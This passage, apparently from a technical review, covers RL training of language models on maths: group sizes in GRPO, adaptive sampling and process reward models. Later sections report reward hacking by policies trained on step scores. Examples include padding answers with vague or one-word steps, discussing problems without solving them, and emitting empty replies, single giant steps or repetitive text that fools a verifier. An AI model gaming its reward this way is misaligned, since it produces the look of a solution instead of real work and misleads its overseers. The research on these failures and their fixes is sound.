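$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}.$$

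In a pair with one correct and one incorrect response, the normalized advantages (each reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation) are always +1 and −1. In a group of 16 with a single success, the success gets +3.87 and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26.

When the same 16 responses are split into eight pairs, the success gets +1, its partner gets −1, and the other 14 failures have no effect. The group of 16 therefore gives the rare success almost four times as much upward weight and spreads the downward weight over all the failures. If each response were instead compared with the average of the others, without normalization, the success would get +1 in both cases.

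This also changes how much a hard prompt counts relative to an easier one. Averaged over many visits, the update for a prompt with success rate $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$ when training uses pairs, and approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in very large groups. A prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time has 19% of the weight of one it solves half the time when training uses pairs, and 32% when it uses groups of 16. Wu and colleagues regard the difference as a design choice and say it is still an open question whether the extra scaling helps. Some variants of GRPO leave the division out.

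### Two responses against sixteen

Wu and colleagues trained three small models on maths problems, using groups of two responses and groups of 16. The models were the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The training sets were MATH, a collection of competition problems, and a similar-sized sample of 7,500 problems from another collection, DAPO-Math.

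All runs made ten passes over the training problems. Each update used 512 responses, either 16 responses to each of 32 problems or two responses to each of 256. The runs with two responses per problem therefore made one-eighth as many updates, and they used a learning rate eight times as high to compensate.

Training with groups of two reached 98.1% of the average score of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% includes what the models could already do before training, so the table shows how much of the improvement remained with groups of two. Accuracy is averaged over the five test benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem.

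| Model and training set | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Share of gain kept | Hours, 2 against 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 94% | 2.1 / 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 103% | 2.4 / 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 85% | 7.1 / 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 89% | 2.1 / 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 94% | 3.6 / 17.7 |

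Results varied more on individual benchmarks. The DeepSeek-distilled model had the largest loss, on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. Its pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, was 42.8% before training. Training with groups of 16 raised it to 56.4%, but groups of two raised it only to 46.8%. With groups of two, the Qwen models trained on DAPO-Math also lost more than four points of average accuracy on AMC23.

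Other differences favoured pairs. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH, pass@32 on AIME 2025 was 38.9% with pairs and 34.2% with groups of 16. Averaged over every model and benchmark, pass@32 was nearly the same, at 57.7% and 57.8%. The 9.6-point AIME gap in favour of groups amounts to about three problems, and the results have no error bars, so that gap is weak evidence that pairs make a model explore less.

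The pair runs used one-eighth of the responses, so this experiment shows that training on pairs takes little compute, but it does not show how the two settings compare when both have the full budget. A longer run on MATH comes closer to that comparison. In that run, Wu and colleagues drew new responses whenever both responses in a pair had the same reward, and the pairs reached higher test accuracy than groups of 16 in less time. They also compared pairs with groups of 16 on programming and on geometry problems with diagrams, with similar results.

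### Prompts the policy rarely solves

Small groups have an obvious weakness on hard prompts. A pair is informative only if one response is correct and the other is not. At a 5% success rate, the probability of that is

$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 9.5\%.$$

A group of 16 is informative unless its responses are all correct or all incorrect, so the probability that it is informative is about $1 - 0.95^{16} = 56\%$. Each time the prompt is sampled, a group of 16 is almost six times as likely as a group of two to provide a training signal.

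But the trainer can sample eight pairs for the same price. The chance that at least one of them is informative is

$$1 - (1-0.095)^8 = 55\%.$$

The remaining difference of one point comes from cases where the only successes fall in the same pair.

If the trainer spreads the eight pairs over successive passes through the data, the policy can improve between passes. Wu and colleagues prove that the pairs are then at least as likely as one large group to produce a correct response, provided the success rate never falls below its starting value. If the success rate rose by one percentage point per pass, from 5% to 12%, the chance of at least one informative pair would be 74%.

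This argument holds only if training with pairs visits each problem eight times as often as training with groups of 16. In the main experiment, both settings made ten passes, so each problem got 20 responses with pairs and 160 with groups of 16. For a problem with a constant success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one informative comparison over the whole run would be 18% with pairs and 80% with groups of 16. Reducing the group size without adding passes therefore saves money partly by learning less often from the hardest problems.

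### A formula for the best group size

With a fixed number of responses per update, smaller groups leave room for more prompts. Zhou and colleagues calculate how this affects the error in the gradient. For $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each, the mean squared error is approximately

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG^2}.$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, and only sampling more prompts reduces this part of the error. The second term is the noise that would remain even if the trainer knew the policy's exact average reward on each prompt. The third is the additional noise from estimating that average with a small group.

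If each update has a budget of $N = BG$ responses, then $B = N/G$ and the error becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G}\Big).$$

Larger groups raise the first term and lower the last. The derivative with respect to $G$ is zero when $c_1 = c_3/G^2$, so the best group size is

$$G^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_3}{c_1}}.$$

Neither the budget nor $c_2$ affects it. The table gives the expression in brackets for two sets of invented constants, both with $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 20$.

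| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_3 = 256$ | 150 | 88 | 60 | **52** | 60 | 88 |
| $c_3 = 4$ | **24** | 25 | 28.5 | 36.3 | 52.1 | 84.1 |

In the first row, groups of 8 or 32 have only 15% more error than groups of 16, the best size. A larger $c_2$ would make these percentage differences smaller, because the second term is the same for every group size.

By this formula, two is the best whole number if $c_3$ is at most six times $c_1$. That would require that gradients differ greatly between prompts, so that covering more prompts helps, and that using a small group's average adds little noise. The $G^2$ in the third term approximates $G(G-1)$, which makes little difference when $G = 64$ but understates the term by half when $G = 2$. With the exact expression, the condition is stricter, and two is best only if $c_3$ is at most twice $c_1$.

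Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K. Each update used 1,024 responses, split into groups of 4 to 128, so they did not test pairs. Averaged over five runs, groups of 32 had the highest accuracy at every checkpoint except the first, but most differences were not statistically significant. If 32 is the true optimum, $c_3$ is about a thousand times $c_1$, and pairs would be far from the best choice.

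Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on MATH, with a single run for each setting. With a budget of 1,024 or 2,048 responses per update, groups of 64 scored highest, at 78.2% in both cases. At 4,096, groups of 128 scored highest, at 77.6%, and all the group sizes were within a point of each other. Groups of four scored between 0.7 and 1.4 points below the best at every budget. The theory doesn't explain why the best group size would change with the budget, and Zhou and colleagues suspect it changed because the set of training problems was finite.

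Gradient error, measured directly on 500 arithmetic questions, helps explain the flat results. With groups of eight, the error was already close to that of an ideal method that uses the policy's true average reward on each question. With groups of 32, the two errors were almost the same.

The link from gradient error to the final policy is looser. The formula determines an upper bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, and Zhou and colleagues point out that reducing this upper bound does not guarantee a better policy. The formula also treats $c_1$ and $c_3$ as constants, although both depend on the policy and can change during training.

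### Larger groups for longer training

The largest experiment on group size is evidence against a single group size being best for every budget. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find how best to divide a total budget of responses among the number of problems per update, the number of responses per problem and the number of updates. Most of their runs trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on maths. They used an easy problem set, with an initial success rate of 30% to 60% on each problem, and a hard one, with rates of at most about 6%.

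The best group size increased with the budget and then levelled off. With small groups, performance improved quickly at first but plateaued early, while with larger groups it improved slowly at first but ended higher. On the easy set, groups of 512 were best at the largest budgets, and larger groups, up to 2,048, did no better. Cheng and colleagues found the same general pattern with Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and two other RL algorithms, although the best size differed between models.

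On hard problems, the best group size levelled off earlier, and groups of 512 did worse than smaller ones. Hard problems need more attempts to produce a success, but very large groups use much of the budget on problems that the policy still can't solve, which leaves fewer updates for problems where it has begun to succeed.

The benefit of larger groups also depended on how success was measured. Larger groups mainly helped the policy solve hard problems at least once in four attempts, while on easy problems they mainly helped it get all four attempts right.

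Cheng and colleagues argue that large groups are useful because of *interference*, where an update that helps with one problem harms performance on another. For a single problem, their theory favours small groups and more updates. When they trained on many problems, the model ended with a success rate near zero on some in the easy set, although it had initially solved each of them at least 30% of the time. At equal compute, groups of 128 gave more even results across problems than groups of eight.

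The argument for spreading pairs over many visits assumes that the success rate on a hard problem does not fall between visits, so interference weakens it. Still, the smallest groups in this sweep had eight responses, so the sweep does not show how soon training with pairs would stop improving.

### What each comparison holds equal

In *C-GRPO* (2026), Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues got a much worse result for pairs than Wu and colleagues did. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on GSM8K for 300 updates at each of several fixed group sizes. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 48.2% with pairs to 52.8% with groups of eight and 54.8% with groups of 32. Groups of 128 reached only 55.3% and took almost four times as long to train as groups of 32. On MATH-500, pairs scored 41.5% and groups of 32 scored 48.5%.

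With standard errors of 2.5 to 3.5 points, the differences between neighbouring group sizes mean little, but the pairs' deficit of about seven points on both benchmarks is harder to dismiss. A simple explanation is that every update used four prompts, whatever the group size, so an update with pairs used only eight responses, compared with 512 in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Even if the policy solved every problem half the time, one update in 16 would contain no informative pair.

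| Experiment | Group sizes | Held equal | What smaller groups changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2 and 16 | Passes over the data, responses per update | Fewer responses and updates in total | Pairs kept 85% to 103% of the gain |
| Fayyazi and colleagues | 2 to 128 | Updates, prompts per update | Fewer responses per update | Pairs about 7 points below groups of 32 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4 to 128 | Responses per update, updates | More prompts per update | Best size 32 to 128, small differences |
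| Cheng and colleagues (main sweep) | 8 to 2,048 | Total responses, prompts per update | More updates, each with fewer responses | Best size rises with the budget |

Much of the disagreement comes from these choices. Cutting the group size alone makes each update noisier and hurts training. If the trainer instead uses the freed responses to add prompts to the update, the noise stays under control and pairs can perform nearly as well as groups of 16. The earlier experiment, in which GRPO improved between groups of four and eight but not between eight and twelve, also fits a pattern of quickly diminishing returns.

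Larger groups also become more useful as training goes on. Early on, the policy solves many prompts only some of the time, and even a noisy comparison usually points in a useful direction. Later, it solves most of the easier prompts almost every time, so pairs on them are rarely informative, and the remaining gains depend on problems where one bad update can undo earlier progress. This would explain why pairs looked good in runs of ten passes and large groups did better at the biggest budgets.

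Cheng and colleagues' results still partly conflict with Zhou and colleagues' formula, which gives the same best group size however many updates a run has. Cheng and colleagues kept the number of problems per update fixed in their main sweep, so larger groups also meant larger updates, which might have helped on their own. But when they fixed the total number of responses per update, the best group size on the easy set still rose with the number of updates. The most likely reason is that the formula assumes fixed constants and new prompts, while long runs change the policy and return to the same problems many times. When Cheng and colleagues cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, groups of 512 overfitted and the best size fell to 256.

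### Different numbers of responses for different prompts

A fixed group size is wasteful when some prompts are much harder than others. Two responses may be plenty for a prompt the policy solves half the time, while 16 may be too few for one it solves once in fifty attempts. Adaptive methods therefore set the number of responses for each prompt during training.

The simplest version drops prompts the model can no longer learn from. In *Search-E1*, Liang, Ma and Chen (2026) trained models to answer questions using a search engine, alternating between GRPO in groups of five and a stage in which the model learns from its own successful searches. After each round, they removed every question that all five new responses had answered correctly. With this rule, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 44.0% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when they kept every question. The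 0.8-point gain is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was 0.6 points.

Zhang and colleagues also shift part of the sampling budget to prompts that the policy has not yet solved. Their method, AERO, has an average budget of 16 responses per prompt but begins with eight. If none of the eight is correct, it draws two more at a time until one is correct or the shared budget runs out. When some but fewer than half of a prompt's responses are correct, it keeps all the correct ones and discards many of the incorrect ones, aiming for equal numbers of each.

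Some groups still contain only successes or only failures. For these, AERO replaces the observed success rate with $(c+1)/(n+2)$, where $c$ is the number of successes in $n$ attempts. If all eight attempts fail, the estimate is 10% instead of zero, so each failure has a small negative advantage and still contributes to the update.

AERO trained on an average of 4.6 responses per prompt, compared with 16 for ordinary GRPO. With the same sampling budget, it cut total training compute by 48% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 47% for a 7-billion-parameter one, and it matched or slightly improved accuracy. For a hard prompt, the update can use only one correct and one incorrect response. A trainer may therefore need to sample many responses to find a useful pair, but can then train on that pair alone, much as in online DPO.

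C-GRPO, the adaptive method of Fayyazi and colleagues, samples two responses and checks whether their answers agree closely enough to stop. If they don't, it increases the group to 4, 8, 16 and finally 32 responses. The trainer sets the required level of agreement using 200 held-out problems with known answers, and recalculates it every 50 updates as the policy improves. For programming tasks, where two correct programs rarely have identical text, sampling stops once a program passes the tests.

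On GSM8K, the method averaged 10.4 responses per prompt by the end of training and scored 57.2%, against 54.8% for fixed groups of 32 and 53.1% for fixed groups of ten. Fayyazi and colleagues treat these accuracies as equal within measurement error. The five other adaptive methods they ran, including AERO, scored between 54.7% and 56.8%, so no adaptive method was clearly more accurate than the others.

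If sampling stops when two maths answers agree, the pair is usually no use for training, because both answers earn the same reward and the trainer discards them. The rule works mainly as a low-compute filter that reserves large groups for prompts on which the policy's answers still vary. It can also discard a prompt on which the policy makes the same mistake twice, even if more attempts would have produced a correct answer.

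The saving is smaller if one counts every sampled response. Recalculating the thresholds took 38,400 responses, the same number that 300 updates would use with four prompts per update and 32 responses per prompt. These responses take less time than those used for updates because the trainer can generate them in large batches and does not train on them. With large batches, training took 3.8 hours instead of 11.7. With the smaller batches in the released code, recalculation took 36% to 47% of training time in a short test.

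A separate test with three repeated runs gives firmer evidence on accuracy. Fayyazi and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct, which started at 82.4% on GSM8K. Training with fixed groups of eight responses raised accuracy to 86.1%, and fixed groups of 32 raised it to 88.5%. The adaptive method reached 88.9% with an average of 5.8 responses per prompt, and sampling stopped after two responses for three-quarters of the prompts.

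## How step-level rewards are built and applied

Process supervision scores each step of a response separately, whereas GRPO and online DPO give every step the same credit or blame. It requires splitting responses into steps, labeling some of them, training a process reward model (PRM) to score new steps, and using its scores to update the policy.

### Cutting a response into steps

Most developers have the model mark where its steps end. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, fine-tuned the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on a new line. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, begin every response with "Step 1:" and let the model number the rest. AdaptiveStep, a method covered in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), instead uses the model's confidence to decide where to divide the steps.

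Where a response is cut into steps limits how precisely a PRM can score it. Solution C contains the incorrect line 4 × 2 = 6. If the model writes all its working on one line, C has a single step, and a PRM can only mark the whole solution wrong. Cutting "4 × 2 = 6" before the equals sign leaves "4 × 2", which contains nothing to judge. Because the policy writes the step boundaries, RL can also change how many steps a response has, and several of the failures below begin with that change.

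### Correct steps and useful steps

A step can be good because it is correct in itself, or because it raises the chance of a correct final answer. The two usually coincide, but the pen problem has exceptions. "One pen costs 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67 pounds" is correct, but a model that continues from it will often compute 12 × 0.67 = 8.04 and wrongly give the change as 1.96. "12 ÷ 3 = 4 pens per pack" is false, because a pack holds three pens, but 4 is the correct number of packs, so the model will likely continue with 4 × 2 = 8 and reach the right answer.

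Labelling rules differ in what they count as a good step. *VersaPRM* (2025) has a language model mark a step as good if it is accurate and logical to try, even if it leads in the wrong direction. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) labels a step by whether it is valid given the steps before it. *Math-Shepherd*, discussed below, defines a good step only by its potential to reach the right answer. Some rules combine validity with this potential. *AutoPRM* (2024) adopts an existing definition in which a step is a significant error if its reasoning is wrong or if the correct solution can't be reached without revising it.

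The chance of success after a step is also different from how much the step changed that chance. Copying out the question changes it very little, but on an easy problem the chance of success afterwards is still high. To find a step's contribution, called its advantage, the trainer has to subtract the chance of success before the step from the chance after it.

### Human labels in PRM800K

For the PRM800K dataset, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the steps in solutions that a GPT-4 model wrote to competition problems. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. They saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards its approach. They produced more than a million labels. After the researchers removed quality-control questions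 and unfinished work, about 800,000 labels remained, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

For most of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative step. They would have marked C "right, wrong" and would not have had to decide whether the last subtraction in D deserves a mark. Labelling this way takes about as much work as judging the whole solution, because a judge without a known answer also has to look for the first mistake. However, the data contains almost no labelled steps that follow an error, so a PRM trained on it largely extrapolates when scoring those steps.

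The PRM learns little from labels on obviously bad solutions, so Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that their current PRM scored highly but that had a wrong final answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. Only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, although 73% of the steps were correct. In a smaller experiment, where a large PRM supplied the labels instead of people, this selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions.

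Human labels contain errors too. To join the main phase of the project, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

### Estimating a step from continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replace human labellers with sampling. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it and have a language model, the completer, finish the solution several times. A program then checks the final answers. The step's *soft* label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. Its *hard* label is 1 if at least one continuation does and 0 otherwise.

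Suppose that six of eight continuations succeed when the completer starts just before a step, and two of eight succeed when it starts just after. The estimated chances of success are 0.75 and 0.25, so the step's advantage is

$$\hat A = \frac{2}{8} - \frac{6}{8} = -0.5.$$

An estimate from eight samples is rough. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{8}} \approx 0.22.$$

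The step probably lowered the success rate, but the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the step had changed nothing and the true success rate was one half at both points, a gap of four or more successes would still occur about 8% of the time. Most steps change the success rate by much less than 0.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 150 continuations at each point.

Hard labels would miss this step, because both points get a 1 for having at least one success. Using more continuations also makes a weak step more likely to get a good label. If a step leaves a 5% chance of success, four continuations give it a good label 19% of the time, and eight do so 34% of the time. When Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand, hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more. At 86% accuracy, the labels on a five-step solution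 would all be right 47% of the time, assuming independent errors.

Soft labels came closer to the human labels as the number of continuations rose, but PRMs trained on soft labels were no better at picking correct solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues used hard labels because these fit an ordinary language-model training program.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) comes closer to labelling the change. It compares a step's success rate with that of the text before it and labels the step positive if the relative score is high enough. For a first step, or when the preceding text has a success rate of zero, it requires a success rate of at least 0.5. The researchers checked 450 labels by hand and corrected 10% of them.

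The compute required grows with both the number of steps and their length. For a ten-step response, the completer starts from ten points, one before each step, and the value at the end is the verifier's result. Eight continuations per point make 80 in total. Their lengths range from ten steps for those from the start to one step for those from the last point, so together they contain as much text as 44 full responses. Doing this for every response in every update would use most of the compute on labelling. Wang, Li and colleagues instead labelled about 440,000 solutions once and trained a PRM on them.

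Another way to save compute is to look only for the first error. If success becomes very unlikely after that error, one can test the middle of the response, then the middle of the half where the chance of success drops, and so on. A ten-step response requires testing about four points. Zheng and colleagues describe OmegaPRM, which uses this kind of divide-and-conquer search.

All these estimates depend on the completer as well as the step. A strong completer may notice that 4 × 2 is not 6 and recover, while a weak one may fail after a good step. Wang, Li and colleagues found that larger completers gave labels closer to human ones, and that a completer gave much worse labels when its training data left out the questions. As the policy improves during RL, estimates made with an older model gradually become less accurate about the policy's chances of success.

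### Labels from language models and proof checkers

A language model can judge each step without generating continuations, even if the final answer is unknown. The labels are less reliable for steps that are harder to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching for documents, used a 32-billion-parameter model to label the steps. That model's labels matched the research team's 84% of the time on 50 responses. Its agreement with a frontier model was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added anything new and useful.

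Labels from a proof checker can still be wrong if the steps are mistranslated. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a written proof into the language of the Lean proof checker and labels it by whether Lean accepts it. In one example, a sound step uses the fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$, but it gets an error label because the translation cites the library's version of this fact in a form that Lean does not accept. The PRM trained on these labels also tends to place the first error earlier than ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution. *LeanPRM* attributes most of this to a difference in labeling rules, but did not test this directly. Its labels mark the first unjustified step, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects whether the solution is valid.

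### Training the PRM

A typical PRM is a language model that reads the problem and the solution so far, and predicts a label at the end of each step. In *OpenR* (2024), an open-source framework, a special token ends every step, and the model learns to predict a plus or a minus right after it. The loss ignores all other positions. If $y_t$ is the label of step $t$ and $r_t$ the predicted probability that the step is good, the loss for that step is

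$$-\,y_t \log r_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t).$$

This also works for soft labels between 0 and 1. The PRM can score all the steps of a finished solution in a single pass, which takes far less compute than sampling continuations.

A PRM can also learn from pairs of candidate steps, by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to steps instead of whole responses. *Generative* PRMs write a critique of the step, then give a verdict. *Implicit* PRMs are trained without step labels, as the next section explains.

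### Ranking and search

The simplest use of a PRM is to choose among finished responses, which leaves the policy unchanged. The trainer has to reduce each response's step scores to a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are accurate and the steps independent. Wang, Li and colleagues take the lowest score. The product favours short solutions. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for five steps and 0.60 for ten, while the minimum is 0.95 for both. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' results. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM picked a correct one 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

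A PRM can also guide the search while a solution is still incomplete. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, the model proposes several next steps for each partial solution, the PRM scores them, and the program extends only the three best paths. This saves compute by not finishing hopeless attempts, but one wrong score can permanently discard a path.

### Preference pairs over single steps

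*Step-DPO* joins step-level feedback to pairwise training. The two halves of a pair are single steps that follow the same correct opening. If $p$ is that opening, $s_w$ the chosen step and $s_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w\mid x,p)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l\mid x,p)}\right).$$

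The Step-DPO loss is the ordinary DPO loss with the shared opening moved into the prompt. Ordinary DPO would not penalise a shared opening either, because the opening's log-probability cancels between the two implicit rewards. But Step-DPO also removes two differences between responses sampled separately, which rarely open with the same words and also differ in everything after the mistake.

Lai and colleagues build the pairs in three stages:

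1. The model answers problems with known solutions, and they keep the wrong answers.
2. A person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected one.
3. The model continues from just before that step until some continuations reach the right answer, and the first step of one of these becomes the chosen one.

In one problem, the model must find the smallest positive number that, when added to 4,609, leaves a certain remainder on division by 12. After three correct steps, it has to reduce −2,505 modulo 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15. The chosen step divides by 12 and gets the correct answer, 3. The plan in the rejected step was fine and only the arithmetic failed, but the loss lowers the probability of the whole step, including the plan, so even a single step can be too coarse a unit for assigning blame.

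In the third stage, as with continuation labels, a wrong step can lead to a right answer, so Lai and colleagues filter the chosen steps further. They also tried using GPT-4 to write the corrected step. This raised accuracy on the MATH competition problems from 54.8% to 55.1%, compared with 55.8% for the model's own steps. GPT-4's steps may have helped less because their wording is improbable under the model's policy, which slows learning.

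With 5,000 pairs each, Step-DPO scored 55.8% against 55.0% for ordinary DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, and 64.1% against 62.5% on a 72-billion-parameter one. The standard error of each score is about 0.7 points, so the result for the smaller model is weak evidence. Each Step-DPO pair also takes more work to make. Besides the two responses and the answer check that a DPO pair needs, it requires another round of sampling after someone locates the error.

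Continuations can replace the person or GPT-4 in the second stage. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) uses them to find the critical steps in wrong responses and builds its pairs there. *GPO* (2025) proves that if the advantage decides which step is preferred, the best policy is also the solution to an RL objective that weights each step by its advantage. That policy gives a step a probability proportional to

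$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x,p)\,e^{A/\beta},$$

which is DPO's formula for the best policy with the step's advantage in place of the reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, the step with an advantage of −0.5 keeps 37% of its original weight relative to a step that changes nothing.

For agents that act on web pages, pairs of actions with a shared starting point can be found in existing attempts, without generating new responses. *What Broke & Why* describes a program that looks for two attempts that reached the same page and then took different actions. If a checker passed one action and failed the other, the two form a pair. For example, setting a priority field to "High" is preferred to setting it to "Low" when the goal was high priority. This works only where attempts reach the same state, which two written solutions to a maths problem seldom do.

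### Policies that add steps

In RL, the trainer can give the policy the PRM's score as a reward at the end of every step, as Wang, Li and colleagues did with PPO. A step's return is then usually the sum of its own score and all later scores. If the scores are positive, the policy can raise this sum by writing more steps.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model listed vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which the PRM scored at 0.98, and then steps of one word or an emoji. Those still scored between 0.12 and 0.20 each, and the total reached 146.42. The objective also included a reward for a correct final answer, but it was far too small to outweigh the step rewards.

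Gao and colleagues propose two fixes. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so good steps get no reward and bad steps get a negative one. Padding a response no longer raises its total reward, but each extra step can lower it, which could favour responses that are too short. *Delta* uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps as the reward. The intermediate scores cancel in the total, so extra steps add nothing.

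Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, change how the scores are combined. Their method, PURE, gives each step the lowest score from that point on, up to and including the worst step. Later steps get a return of zero. Take the solution that ends in 10 − 8 = 3, with invented scores:

| | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 10 − 8 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Return with the sum | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
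| Return with the minimum | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Adding five filler steps at the start, each scoring 0.9, would raise the first step's summed return to 5.5 but leave the minimum at −0.8. However, using the minimum penalizes the two correct steps for the third, much as an outcome reward does.

PURE needs little new code. It replaces each score $r_i$ with

$$\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

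and then adds up the results as before. When the temperature $T$ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. Cheng and colleagues used 0.1.

When a 7-billion-parameter maths model was trained on the sum of its step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the model was well below its starting accuracy. The process reward model had scored steps that discuss the problem higher than steps that solve it, so the maths model learned to discuss problems without solving them. When the lowest step score was used instead of the sum, training stayed stable for over 200 updates.

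It stayed stable only until about update 270, when the policy began to exploit the PRM in a different way, with empty responses or phrases such as "Thank you." The PRM reads from left to right, so it scores a harmless first step highly even when nothing follows. In another variant, Cheng and colleagues compared each step's score with the average step score of the other responses. This penalised responses with many steps, so the policy began writing its whole solution as one enormous step, which made the PRM useless for judging individual steps.

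Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent the late failure in the main run. But a run with the PRM's rewards doubled collapsed within five updates, after the verifier began to accept long, repetitive responses that happened to contain the right answer.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives the final answer priority over the PRM's score. On a problem whose answer is 117, a correct response earns 1. A response of 118, a known near miss, earns 0.6 before any penalty, and the PRM scores only responses with other answers. Any response that repeats the same steps without reaching 117 loses 0.3. A trainer can write such rules for one problem, but listing the near misses for thousands of problems would take a lot of labelling.

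### VeriGate

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the verifier to decide when the PRM may influence training. If a group contains both correct and incorrect responses, the update is ordinary GRPO. If all the responses are correct, there is no reward-driven update. The PRM's scores are used only if every response is wrong, when GRPO alone would provide no learning signal. Before training, every response was wrong for 46% of MATH prompts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and for 83% of prompts in the harder DAPO-Math collection.

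For a group of wrong responses, let $r_{i,k}$ be the PRM's score for step $k$ of response $i$, which has $S_i$ steps. Each step gets the sum of its own and all later scores, and the trainer compares this with the average over every step in the group:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k},\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}.$$

All tokens in a step share that step's advantage. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a response style that shifts or scales all the sums $c_{i,j}$ for a prompt equally leaves the advantages unchanged, so the policy gains nothing by adopting it.

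The proof does not cover padding in a single response. Suppose one wrong response has three steps and another has six, and the PRM gives every step 0.5. The sums from each step onward are 1.5, 1 and 0.5 for the short response and fall from 3 to 0.5 for the long one, and the average of all nine is 1.5. Only the first three steps of the long response get positive advantages, so the summed scores still favour extra steps when every response is wrong. The gate limits this effect because the PRM loses its influence as soon as one response to the prompt is correct.

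The published ablations suggest that the gate matters more than the credit-assignment method. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's mean score across the six benchmarks.

| Training | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, verifier only | 24.8 |
| Product of PRM scores as the reward | 10.0 |
| The same, with the gate | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without summing later scores | 25.3 |
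| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Adding the gate to the crude product reward raised the mean by almost 17 points. With the gate in place, replacing that reward with VeriGate's step-level advantages added about one more point. Most of VeriGate's lead over GRPO comes from one benchmark, AMC. A variant of GRPO that uses no PRM reached 26.6%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate led GRPO by 1.6 points.

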